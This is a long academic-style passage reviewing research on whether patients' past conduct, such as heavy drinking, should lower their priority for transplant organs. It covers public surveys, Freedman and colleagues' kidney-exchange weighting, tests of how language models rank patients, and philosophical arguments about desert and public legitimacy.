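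Chan and colleagues explain this with a distinction from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. Under the code, people act recklessly if they know their conduct is risky, and negligently if they don't know but should. So a drinker who knew the danger to his kidneys was reckless, one who could easily have found out was negligent, and one who had no way to find out was neither. Participants may have thought that ignorance reduces fault whatever the reason for it. But when they had to choose, they may have asked whether B had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the danger. On that view, a patient who had the opportunity should have taken it and can be expected to bear the consequences, while one who didn't made no mistake he could have recognised and should have the same chance as someone who never drank.

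They also suggest a practical explanation. It is hard to establish what a patient knew years ago, and easier to establish what a reasonable person in his position could have learned, so people may prefer to base a life-or-death decision on the second. This reasoning makes sense for a hospital, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the participants' judgments, because the researchers had told them what B knew. It would apply only if the participants were thinking about a general rule for real patients.

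The two judgments may not divide so neatly. The Access group's average rating of fault lies between those of the other groups, and failing to find a difference of 0.2 points with about 150 people per group does not show that there is none. Chan and colleagues also combined random draws with choices for B, which hides a rise in the share choosing a random draw, from 23% to 28% to 37% across the three groups. Blame and the preference against B might both weaken gradually as B's excuse improves.

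The allocation results also look more certain than they should. The standard error for the No-Access effect, 0.14, is about what 1,335 independent decisions would produce. But 445 people made three decisions each, and someone who favours the abstainer over the drinker will probably favour the non-smoker over the smoker. So the evidence that access matters is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests.

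In a second mediation analysis, access affected allocation almost entirely through judgments of fault. This seems to conflict with the idea that people use one standard for assigning fault and another for allocating kidneys. However, the researchers merged the Knowledge and Access groups for this analysis, so the stronger blame for patients who knew the risk raised the average blame in the merged group. They also note that they do not know whether participants blamed B and therefore chose A, or chose A and then blamed B to justify it.

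The No-Access result is perhaps the most important for the distinction between causal and moral responsibility. On the usual philosophical view of moral responsibility, B's ignorance should excuse him, yet 62% still gave A the kidney, and participants on average still agreed somewhat that B was responsible for his kidney failure. Many of them may have been responding to the fact that B's behaviour caused it. Or they may have reasoned that B could know heavy drinking, smoking and drug abuse were bad for him without knowing about the danger to his kidneys, which was the only knowledge the scenario ruled out. Chan and colleagues name this as a question for later work.

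### Desert or a guess about survival

About two-thirds of participants chose A, although the scenario gave A and B equal prospects. Survival can explain that choice only if some participants did not believe this. The attention checks asked whether B had stopped and what the patients had known, but not about prognosis. Someone who has watched a relative relapse may doubt the doctor's optimism. *They Had It Coming!* reports that people judge individuals of bad moral character to be less healthy, as well as more deserving of their condition, so a participant who disapproved of B might have pictured him as sicker than the scenario described.

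Even the information about knowledge could have changed participants' expectations. A man who drank heavily without knowing it could damage his kidneys, and stopped as soon as he found out, seems more likely to stay sober than one who knew the risk and drank anyway. Participants in the No-Access group may therefore have given B more of a chance because they trusted his recovery more, not because they blamed him less.

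Chan and colleagues, however, found a pattern that fits a judgment about responsibility much better than a guess about survival. They asked participants how much voluntary control people have over drinking, drug abuse and smoking. Those who believed in more control blamed B more for missing the kidney, and were less inclined to call it unfair to take his behaviour into account. The same belief should have reassured anyone worried only about relapse, since a patient who can control his drinking can stay off it. These results concern ratings of fault and fairness, and the researchers did not report whether belief in control also predicted who got the kidney.

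In *Allocation of transplantable organs*, Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001) asked prospective jurors in the United States to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients. One group had a history of drinking or smoking and, in every scenario, a poorer prognosis. On average, the jurors gave that group 33 organs. This figure is weak evidence about their views on desert, since anyone who wanted the organs to do the most good would also have favoured the other group.

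In some scenarios, drinking or smoking had caused the patients' organ failure, while in others it had only worsened their chances after a transplant. The jurors gave significantly fewer organs to patients whose behaviour had caused the disease. The behaviour was equally unhealthy and came with a poorer prognosis in both cases, so the jurors seem to have judged patients for causing their own need for a transplant.

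Jurors who had never smoked discriminated most against patients with unhealthy histories, and current smokers discriminated least. Smokers may understand better how hard it is to stop, or they may imagine themselves on the waiting list. Either way, a system trained on such answers would rank patients differently depending on how many of the jurors smoked.

*Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation*, by contrast, found that respondents' decisions were affected by patients' prognosis but not by whether the patients' behaviour had caused their organ failure. Its questionnaires compared intravenous drug users, cigarette smokers and people who ate high-fat diets, and different versions varied the prognosis and whether the behaviour was the cause. Respondents gave fewer organs to the drug users than to the others, even when the drug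 users had better transplant outcomes.

Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. Ubel and colleagues' jurors each considered four scenarios, so they could compare patients who had caused their illness with patients who had not. In the other study, causation varied between questionnaire versions, so respondents who saw only one version could not make that comparison. The studies also covered different behaviours. Drinking and smoking are legal and common, so respondents may not hold them against patients without a further reason, such as a causal link to the illness. They may disapprove of intravenous drug use enough to hold it against patients even without such a link.

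If so, respondents penalised drug users for something other than causing their need. The penalty could still reflect a desert judgment, if they thought illegal conduct weakens a person's claim to public resources. It could also reflect distaste for a type of person, which has no clear connection with anything the person chose. A rule about responsibility for illness would misrepresent both attitudes, since it would not change the priority of a drug user whose kidneys failed for genetic reasons.

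People can also favour some patients over others for reasons other than prognosis or fault. *One and done?*, a paper about patients who need a second transplant, describes an American study in which respondents favoured patients with better prospects. This preference was slightly stronger when the other patients' poorer prospects came from a previous transplant than when they came from a blood marker. Nobody is to blame for a failed transplant, but respondents may have thought that these patients had already had a turn. Ruling out prognosis therefore narrows the possible explanations, but desert is not the only one left.

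### The drinker and the prisoner

The British public gave a similar ranking in a 1990s survey. For *Assessing priorities for allocation of donor liver grafts*, Neuberger, Adams and colleagues (1998) arranged interviews with 1,000 members of the public and 200 family doctors, and sent a questionnaire to 100 gastroenterologists, 78 of whom gave usable answers. Each respondent had to allocate four livers among eight patients drawn from real referrals. Unless otherwise stated, every patient had a good chance of living normally for at least another ten years.

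One patient was a 45-year-old garage owner with a wife and two young children, who had drunk heavily since he was 18 and had two months to live. Another was a 50-year-old man serving a long sentence for grievous bodily harm. All three groups of respondents gave both men low priority, and respondents named these two most often when asked which patient least deserved a liver. They judged the drinker this way despite his urgent need and young family, although Chan and colleagues' earlier work with Freedman had found that many people want dependants to count in a patient's favour.

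Respondents had some reason to doubt that the drinker would do as well as the others, because his case description did not say that he had stopped drinking and his kidneys were also failing. Neuberger and colleagues report that transplant patients with alcoholic liver disease survived about as long as other patients with cirrhosis. Up to 80% of the patients with alcoholic liver disease drank again to some degree, but this seldom damaged the new liver. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent research that found relapse to be the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. A respondent who expected the average drinker to waste the liver was probably too pessimistic, but a return to heavy drinking is a real danger.

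Prognosis explains the prisoner's low rank much less well. According to Times Higher Education, the public preferred a pregnant woman to him, although his chance of survival was higher. She had liver cancer and only a one in ten chance of a cure, even with a transplant. Sympathy for her and her baby may account for much of this preference, but respondents were clearly not trying to get the most years of life from each liver. Nothing in the case connected the prisoner's crime with his liver, so his illness was not his fault either. Like the criminal in the Moral Machine, he ranked low for something unrelated to the danger he was in.

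Doctors made such judgments too. When respondents chose general criteria, the public's top three were age, outcome and time on the waiting list. The gastroenterologists chose outcome first, then the likelihood of returning to work or to caring for a family, and then whether the liver disease was unrelated to alcohol. So the specialists endorsed alcohol as a criterion more readily than the public did, even though the public had given the drinker lower priority when judging individual cases. People may apply a standard to individuals that they would not choose as a general rule.

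### Past conduct and predicted conduct

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 British adults, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, about thirteen factors that might affect priority for a liver. Respondents could say that a factor should raise or lower priority, or that it was irrelevant. Nearly everyone (92.9%) wanted to favour patients with a better chance of survival. Most also wanted to favour patients who had drunk less in the past, and 76.5% wanted to favour those who were likely to drink less in future.

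Most respondents considered crime irrelevant, whether past or predicted. This is compatible with Neuberger and colleagues' finding about the prisoner, because the earlier respondents had to leave four of the eight patients without a liver. A slight feeling against the prisoner was enough to place him among those four, whereas the later respondents were free to disregard a criminal record. Drinking remained important in both formats, much as lawfulness did in the Moral Machine when visitors could use a slider to choose equal treatment.

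Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey does not show whether respondents counted past drinking as a matter of desert or as a sign of future drinking. They also ran a small experiment that bears on the question. Participants read about a patient whose new liver was twice as likely to fail within six months as another patient's. Half were told the cause was an immune system primed to attack the liver, and the other half were told the patient was less likely to take his anti-rejection medication. An AI system made the prediction from a genetic test and was right 90% of the time.

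In the immune case, 91.9% agreed that the other patient should have priority, compared with 69.8% in the medication case. The patient who would neglect his medication therefore fared better, although the danger was the same and the conduct would be his own. He should have fared worse if people simply added blame to prognosis. Respondents may have been reluctant to hold a future failing against him when he had not yet done anything wrong. They may also have doubted that anyone could predict behaviour so accurately, or thought that a tendency detectable in the genes was bad luck. Whatever the reason, this result suggests that people do not readily extend desert judgments to conduct that is merely expected.

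### Miners, vaccine refusers and people with alcohol use disorder

Sylvester and Haeder (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, surveyed 4,177 Americans in March and April 2022, when refusing the COVID-19 vaccine had become a political issue. Respondents rated whether each of four patients should be eligible for a transplant, on a scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". Neuroscience News' *Public Favors Some Organ Recipients Over Others* describes the patients. One had a genetic condition that had destroyed his kidneys, and another had black lung disease after a working life in a coal mine. Another was unvaccinated and needed new lungs because of COVID-19, and the last had alcohol use disorder and needed a liver.

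The miner generally received the most support, followed by the kidney patient, the unvaccinated patient and the person with alcohol use disorder. The patients' race and ethnicity, which the researchers signalled through names, made little difference. Texas A&M (2025), Haeder's university, reports that conservatives distinguished between the unvaccinated patient and the one with alcohol use disorder, while liberals generally did not. An allocation rule learned from the public will depend more on whom the designers ask when political disagreement about a behaviour is wider.

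The miner's ranking is hard to reconcile with a simple form of luck egalitarianism, which would put the kidney patient first. Coal mining is a known risk, and a man who spends his life at it has arguably chosen to endanger his lungs, whereas a genetic disease is pure bad luck. Respondents may have thought that the miner had little choice of work, or that he had earned help by doing a hard and useful job. If they thought he had earned it, they were judging positive desert, which surveys about drinkers and smokers never test.

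The comparison is imperfect because the patients needed different organs for different illnesses, and respondents may have expected a patient very ill with COVID-19 to do badly with new lungs. They also rated each patient separately, so they could call all four eligible, whereas in Chan and colleagues' experiment someone had to go without. A low rating is therefore harsher than second place in that experiment, because it is closer to a judgment that the person should not get an organ at all.

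A survey can avoid the first of these problems by varying conduct independently of everything else. Reeskens, Roosma and Wanders (2021) did this for intensive care in *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*. They asked a representative sample of 1,461 Dutch people to choose between two patients whose age, weight, occupation and compliance with pandemic rules were randomly assigned. This separates the effect of rule-breaking from that of age or weight. However, refusing a vaccine differs from ignoring distancing rules because it makes the refuser's own illness more likely to be severe. Respondents could then blame a refuser for needing intensive care, as well as for failing in a duty to others.

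### How far the surveys agree

*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* says that lay people consistently want fault to count, whether it lies in drinking, smoking, taking drugs or declining vaccination. *One and done?* describes a review of 15 studies of community preferences that found no broad consensus on how to balance moral deservingness against benefit, social value and other criteria. These findings can both be right, because patients with a stigmatised or unhealthy history were nearly always given lower priority in the studies above, while the review concerned how much that history should weigh against everything else.

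Expected benefit usually weighs more than responsibility for illness. *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* summarises many public surveys in which benefit was the leading criterion and the one that troubled respondents least. Time on the waiting list was also important. *One and done?* reports that 91% of British university employees surveyed thought a patient's ability to survive and benefit was important in choosing who gets a liver, while 72% thought it was important whether the disease had occurred naturally or through alcoholism.

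Such percentages show how many people think a factor matters, but not how much survival those people would give up to favour a patient who was not at fault. Chan and colleagues' participants never faced that trade-off, because A was always less at fault and B never had better prospects. Chan and colleagues suggest studying liver transplants next. Many programmes require patients with alcohol-related disease to abstain for six months before a transplant, and some will die before then. These patients might gain more from an immediate transplant than anyone else on the list, so a respondent who wants them to wait would have to accept giving the liver to someone who would gain less from it.

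## Two ways machines take on these judgments: fitted weights and trained language models

People's preference for patients who did not cause their own illness can enter a program in two ways. Designers can collect people's choices and turn them into weights, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney exchange. Or they can ask a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and then trained further to give the kind of answers its developers want. Fitted weights show how much drinking counts against a patient, but a language model contains no such number, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers, which vary with the model and how they ask.

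### The attributes people named

For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues gathered answers through Mechanical Turk between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. They first asked 100 people to imagine that a country was writing a new policy for allocating kidneys. Each person named four attributes that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped those the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

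Age had the most support, with 80 people for using it and 10 against. Controllable health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 for, 5 against), and general health third (44 for, 9 against). Support then fell sharply, with 18 people for considering dependants and 9 for considering a criminal record. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably inflated its count, but most respondents who named health behaviour had to think of it themselves.

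This is good evidence that people readily think of conduct when considering who should get a kidney, but weaker evidence about desert. Someone who wrote "drug use" may have been thinking about relapse, and the researchers, not the respondents, grouped such answers by whether people generally see the behaviour as controllable. The count for criminal record may be too low, because respondents could name only four attributes and were thinking about health policy. Freedman and colleagues suggest that perhaps 30 of the 100 would have said yes if asked about it directly.

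The researchers kept the three most popular categories and dropped the rest, including criminal record. Criminal record had the least connection to how long a kidney will last, so it would have been the best evidence about desert.

### Eight patients and 28 choices

Next, the researchers gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people saw every pair and chose who in each should get the only kidney, which produced 8,092 choices.

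The table shows how often respondents chose each patient, and the score that the researchers fitted to the choices.

| Patient | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinker, skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
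| 70, rare drinker, skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Respondents held heavy drinking against a patient more than a history of skin cancer. Someone who cared only about survival might do the same if they thought past drinking was the worse sign, since skin cancer in remission may never return and five drinks a day can damage more than the kidneys. The descriptions mentioned drinking only before diagnosis, because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the waiting list. But they did not rule out a relapse, and they did not give the two patients equal prospects, as Chan and colleagues later did. The penalty for drinking therefore reflects both blame and worry about the future, and we don't know how much of each.

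### What the scores predict

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, so dividing one patient's score by the sum of both scores predicts how often that patient will win. Take two healthy 30-year-olds, one of whom rarely drank and the other of whom drank heavily:

P(rare drinker wins) = 1.000 ÷ (1.000 + 0.103) = 0.91

The model predicts that the rare drinker will be chosen about nine times in ten. At the other ages and states of health, the predicted share is between 0.86 and 0.90, so the penalty for drinking is much the same regardless of age or health.

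The scores also show how people weigh drinking against age and health. If the heavy drinker is 30 and the rare drinker is 70, and both are otherwise healthy, the model puts the younger patient's chance of being chosen at 0.103 ÷ (0.103 + 0.070), or 0.60. About four choices in ten would therefore go to the older patient, who presumably has far fewer years to gain. If the younger patient has also had skin cancer, the older one would be chosen about two times in three. The surveys that held prognosis equal could not reveal this trade-off.

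These predictions are approximate because the researchers had only seven adjustable scores to fit to 28 pairs. The eighth, the top score, could be set at 1 because only the ratios between scores matter. The scores measure how often people choose a patient, not how much they care. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scores more than four times as high as an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer, but Freedman and colleagues caution that this doesn't make saving her four times as important.

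### Breaking ties between transplant plans

The kidney exchange program searches for swaps between patients with incompatible donors. In the simplest swap, two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Longer cycles are possible, but surgeons must carry out all the operations at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Most exchanges therefore limit cycles to two, three or four pairs.

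Freedman and colleagues ran the search twice. They first counted every patient equally and found the largest number who could receive a kidney. Then they considered only plans that treated that many patients and picked the one with the highest total score.

Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The type A patient can swap donors with either type B patient, but not both. The first search gives no basis for choosing between them. The second picks the patient with the higher score, so if the two differ only in their drinking, the heavy drinker does not get the kidney.

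If the program can treat three patients in one cycle or two in another, it chooses the three, even if the patient it leaves out ranks above the two it treats instead. The researchers set this limit because they had asked respondents only to choose between individuals, and had no evidence about whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others.

Using the scores to break ties changed who got a kidney. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with pairs joining and leaving the pool and half of all planned transplants falling through. The program matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. It matched every kind of patient at about that rate without the scores, but when it used them, it matched the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones.

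That gap reflects age and cancer as well as drinking. Healthy 30-year-olds who drank heavily did better with the scores than without them, because their youth helped them more than their drinking hurt. They still lost every direct tie against an otherwise identical person who had rarely drunk.

### Why hard-to-match patients paid

The scores mattered mostly for patients whose blood type, or whose donor's blood type, made a match difficult. A patient with type O can receive only a type O kidney, and a donor with type AB can give only to a patient with type AB. Pairs with either problem are called "underdemanded." They compete for too few suitable partners, so the program often has to choose between them. With the scores, high-scoring underdemanded pairs found a match substantially more often, and low-scoring ones substantially less often. Other pairs found a match at similarly high rates with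 or without the scores.

This has an odd consequence for anyone who defends the penalty as a matter of desert. Two patients might have drunk the same amount for the same number of years. If one is easy to match, the penalty will barely affect her. If the other has type O blood, he may lose a tie today, stay in the pool, and lose another tomorrow. A luck egalitarian could accept that drinkers should bear some burden for their choices, but would hardly want blood type, which is pure luck, to decide which of them bear it.

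To check that only the order of the patients mattered, Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal weights in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998, and so on down to 0.993). The program then matched almost the same proportions of each kind of patient. When two patients are tied, the program chooses the one with the higher weight, however small the difference.

The size of the weights can matter when two plans differ by more than one patient. Suppose one plan treats the top-ranked and bottom-ranked patients, and another treats the second and third. The first plan has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against 0.339), but the second has the higher total under the nearly equal weights (1.997 against 1.993). The simulations suggest that such cases are too rare to affect the overall pattern, or that they cancel out.

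A designer therefore cannot soften the penalty for drinking by shrinking the scores. Halving the gap between the drinker and the abstainer would leave their order unchanged, so the drinker would lose just as many ties.

### Limits of the study, and exercises with a fixed list

Freedman and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. Their respondents may not represent the public and lacked relevant information, for instance the prognosis for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. A real system would need to use more than two values for age and involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. The researchers take no position on whether their simulations count for or against prioritising patients, but they expect the burden of prioritisation to fall on underdemanded pairs whatever weights a fuller process produces.

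They also say that a machine making moral decisions should be able to identify why an act is wrong as well as that it is wrong. Their own scores fall short of this because they mix blame with worry about relapse, so the program cannot treat a patient differently when only one of these reasons applies.

Freedman and colleagues asked people to name attributes before comparing patients, which gave the public some control over what the comparisons covered. Other exercises have used lists that the organisers drew up. The US transplant network asked patients, professionals and the public to weigh considerations for continuous distribution, a system that ranks transplant candidates by a single combined score. The considerations included medical urgency but not responsibility for one's own illness. WeBuildAI, a project that let the people involved in a food-donation service help design its allocation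 algorithm, compared organisations on factors such as travel distance and local poverty, and also left out blame. Since neither exercise offered past conduct as a factor, we can't tell from the results whether participants would have wanted to penalise it.

A fixed list can still include past conduct that counts in someone's favour. Freedman and colleagues describe how the committee's weights in the US kidney exchange already took account of whether a patient had previously donated an organ. One could defend this priority as something the donor has earned, or as a way to encourage others to donate. A system that accepts the first reason still gives some weight to desert, even if it never penalises anyone for drinking.

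### Language models and lawful pedestrians

A language model can rank patients or pedestrians without anyone collecting the public's choices for that purpose. Researchers therefore test models by giving them the same dilemmas that people answered. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) did this with four models, including GPT-4. The models generally agreed with people about saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be more extreme than people's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the comparison to 52 models.

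The scenarios in these tests vary whether pedestrians are obeying the law, along with the other factors from the original website. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that not every scenario includes every factor. Researchers can calculate a model's AMCE for lawfulness, the difference between how often it spares lawful and unlawful pedestrians, just as they do for people.

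The newest and largest test covers 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 scenarios and calculated nine AMCEs for each model. He then combined the nine differences between the model and the public into a single distance:

distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences)

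Larger models came closer to the public, though slowly. A tenfold increase in parameters, the values a model learns in training, was associated with a distance about 21% smaller. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones.

We can infer little about lawfulness from this finding alone, because a shorter distance can come with a better or worse match on that factor. If the public's AMCE for lawfulness is about 0.35, a model that matches people on the other eight factors but ignores lawfulness will have a distance of 0.35, the same as a model that differs from people by about 0.12 on every factor. The first model would treat jaywalkers exactly like everyone else, while the second would show most of the public's preference against them or slightly exceed it.

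A shorter distance is also probably not always an improvement. The human values come from the website's forced choices, in which visitors favoured executives over homeless people. But when the same visitors were given a slider for status, they set it to equal treatment. A model that copied the preference for executives would come closer to the public by this measure but move away from what the public said it wanted. Takemoto notes that nobody has yet shown to what extent a shorter distance means better moral judgment in practice.

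### Language models and patients who drink

The results for kidney cases are clearer because researchers have reported them separately for each attribute. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares people's choices with those of nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

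The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, number of dependants, and daily drinks before diagnosis (none, one or two). When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models agreed with people much less about dependants. People favoured patients with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour patients with fewer.

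The preference for lighter drinkers was unstable when the difference was small. At the default temperature of 1, eight of the nine models favoured a patient who had one drink a day over one who had two. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At 0, seven of those eight switched to the heavier drinker. Six of the seven still gave usable answers at 2, and all six favoured the heavier drinker there too. The ninth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the heavier drinker at every setting. Raising and lowering the temperature should not have the same effect, so something else may have differed between the runs. In any case, the models' choices about one extra drink a day are too unstable to carry much weight.

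For the second test, Dickerson and colleagues gave the models Freedman and colleagues' eight patients, who differ much more in how much they drank. Every model agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. They disagreed about the four in the middle, where youth and light drinking favor different patients. The table shows how often people and four of the models chose each of these patients.

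| Patient | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 57% | 43% | 60% | 72% |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 56% | 72% | 68% | 58% | 47% |
| 30, heavy drinker, skin cancer | 44% | 29% | 34% | 42% | 53% |
| 70, rare drinker, skin cancer | 36% | 43% | 51% | 41% | 31% |

People ranked the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily above the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. Five of the nine models reversed this order. Two of these, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranked every rare drinker above every heavy drinker. The two DeepSeek models ranked every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old, regardless of how much they drank. How a hospital treated heavy drinkers would therefore depend greatly on which model it relied on.

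Even a single model's rankings could change depending on whether it saw its earlier answers. Each model could see them in the main test. When Dickerson and colleagues hid them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped putting drinking first and favoured the younger patient throughout. Kidney committees would not expect a patient's priority to depend on whether other patients had been discussed in the same conversation.

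A third test is more revealing about desert because it included the number of serious crimes a patient had committed. A criminal record has no obvious bearing on how well a kidney will work, although a model might associate crime with a shorter or less settled life. The test used cases that had divided people in an earlier study. People were sometimes willing to overlook a worse criminal record if the patient had children to support or had drunk less, but the models often favoured the patient with fewer crimes regardless. On this attribute, some models seem to be more rigid than the public whose writing they were trained on.

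### Coins the models did not flip

When people in these studies could choose to flip a coin, they did so fairly evenly across the pairs of patients. The models almost never chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the option most, but still much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin flip with other statements, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Some models responded to the change, but none became as undecided as people.

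Asking the models the same question repeatedly did not reproduce human disagreement either. On average, 17% of people's choices in the first test went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for eight of the models. So if a sizeable minority of the public thinks that drinking should not count, a model that follows the majority will almost never give that minority's answer, even if asked the same question 60 times.

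This matters more for desert than for attributes nearly everyone agrees on. A sizeable minority of Chan and colleagues' participants preferred a random draw to penalising the patient with the unhealthy history. A fitted model can preserve that split if its designers keep the share of people who chose each answer, but these language models reduced it to one recommendation.

### Training on people's choices

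If a model's priorities differ from the public's, its developers can fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the answers they want. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on choices from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained the models on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the last 10. Their method trains a small set of added parameters and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

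Accuracy rose considerably. Qwen 3, the best of the four, went from predicting 58% of the choices to 77% when it had to pick one of the two patients, and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree, which sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well on the same data. This is unsurprising because each patient had only three attributes and the useful information was in the 3,960 human choices.

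Fine-tuning also made the models harsher towards heavier drinkers. The four models had chosen the lighter drinker significantly less often than people did, but after fine-tuning they did so at close to the human rate. This is better alignment by the researchers' measure. Whether it is also an improvement depends on whether the public is right to hold drinking against a patient, which can't be determined from accuracy scores.

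The models were worse at learning when people hesitate. They seem to have learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not what makes them undecided. None of the models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. They often did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the human had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the human had flipped a coin.

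The researchers also tested whether language models could learn one person's views from examples, by showing each model 20 of that person's choices and asking it to predict the next 20. Most models improved little or not at all, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. A small neural network, trained separately on each person's first 20 choices, reached 82%. So the 20 choices revealed a good deal about what a person cared about, possibly including whether drinking mattered to them, but the language models failed to use them.

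### Responsible, but not lower on the list

The most recent study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), adapted Chan and colleagues' kidney cases for a range of open-source and commercial models. Like people, the models largely agreed that patients were morally responsible for behaviour that harmed their health, but they "overwhelmingly refuse" to let that responsibility affect who gets the kidney. In the original experiment, most participants gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy history.

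This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, in which most models favoured the lighter drinker and rarely flipped a coin. The difference may come from the cases. Chan and colleagues' second experiment gave both patients the same prospects, whereas the comparisons of drinkers in Dickerson and colleagues' first two tests did not specify how long either patient would live. A model that treated heavy drinking as a sign of poor survival could favour the lighter drinker when the patients' prospects were unstated, and be neutral when they were equal. If so, the models penalised drinking for a forward-looking reason, not because they judged heavy drinkers less deserving.

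Developers may also have trained newer models to avoid discriminating between patients, or the questions about responsibility may have made the models' answers more cautious. Running the same models on the same pair of patients, with and without a statement that their prospects are equal, would help separate these explanations, as would leaving out the questions about responsibility.

Whatever the cause, someone who asked these models only whether patients are responsible for their illness would find that they seem to share the public's view, and would wrongly expect them to allocate kidneys as the public does. A hospital that used one of them would leave out a judgment that most of Chan and colleagues' participants acted on, without anyone there having decided to. Fine-tuning the model on people's choices might well restore that judgment, as it did for drinking in Dickerson and colleagues'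 experiment, and the hospital might not notice that either.

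## The case for following the public's judgments

A designer can have reasons to let an algorithm consider patients' past conduct without believing that the public is always right about who deserves what. The public may be entitled to a say in how its hospitals choose, or it may be fair for people to bear the consequences of risks they took. A penalty might also discourage dangerous habits, and some countries already give patients priority for something they did. These arguments support different rules, and several would require an algorithm to depart from the survey answers it learned from.

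### The public's claim on its hospitals

Chan and colleagues deny that their surveys show who ought to get a kidney. They think popular opinion can still matter in practice, assuming that hospital policies should not conflict too much with local moral standards. One reason to accept this assumption is that people who pay for public hospitals may have a right to limit what those hospitals do. Another is that a hospital may lose its community's trust if its policies offend people, which would make it harder to treat anyone. Even act consequentialists could accept the second reason, although they believe the right act is the one that makes the future best and so treat a patient's past only as evidence of what will happen next.

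Trust is especially important in transplantation because the organs come from the public too. Albertsen (2016), in *Drinking in the last chance saloon*, reports that about 15,000 people in the United States are waiting for a liver and about 7,000 livers become available each year. A 1% fall in donations would mean about 70 fewer livers a year. The footballer George Best began drinking again soon after a liver transplant in 2002, and the BBC reported that this had put some families off donating a relative's liver. But this is a single case, and it concerned drinking after a transplant, not before one. Trust can also fail between patients and their doctors, since patients who expect their drinking to count against them have a reason to hide it.

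The assumption that policies should not conflict "too much" with public morality sets a loose limit. Chan and colleagues' participants usually gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy history, but on average they were neutral about whether it would be unfair for a doctor to decide that way. A public with such mixed feelings might accept either a rule that counts drinking against a patient or one that ignores it.

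On this argument, a value learner should find out which policies people would refuse to accept, and avoid them. Choices between two patients are a poor guide to this. In Neuberger and colleagues' survey, the British public gave the heavy drinker low priority, yet alcohol was not among the three criteria they most wanted doctors to use. Designers would therefore have to ask the people the hospital serves about rules as well as cases. If both kinds of rule proved acceptable, the appeal to legitimacy would not favour either.

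### When someone has to lose

Others defend the public's ranking because they think it is fair. According to *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009), Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler argued in 1991 that people with alcohol-related liver failure might fairly have lower priority than people whose livers failed for other reasons. Albertsen gives this view a luck egalitarian basis. He imagines two men, Jack and James, who have similar education and incomes, know the same facts about alcohol and have no family history of alcoholism. Only Jack drinks to excess. Twenty years later both need a liver, James for a reason unrelated to alcohol. Albertsen would give the first suitable liver to James because Jack's choices have weakened his claim to help, though he still has one.

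The example depends on the two men having similar backgrounds, because Jack's claim would be stronger if poverty or his upbringing had pushed him towards drink. Albertsen therefore favours assessing patients individually rather than lowering the priority of everyone with alcohol-related disease. He also wants society to reduce the effects of bad circumstances, both inside and outside the transplant system.

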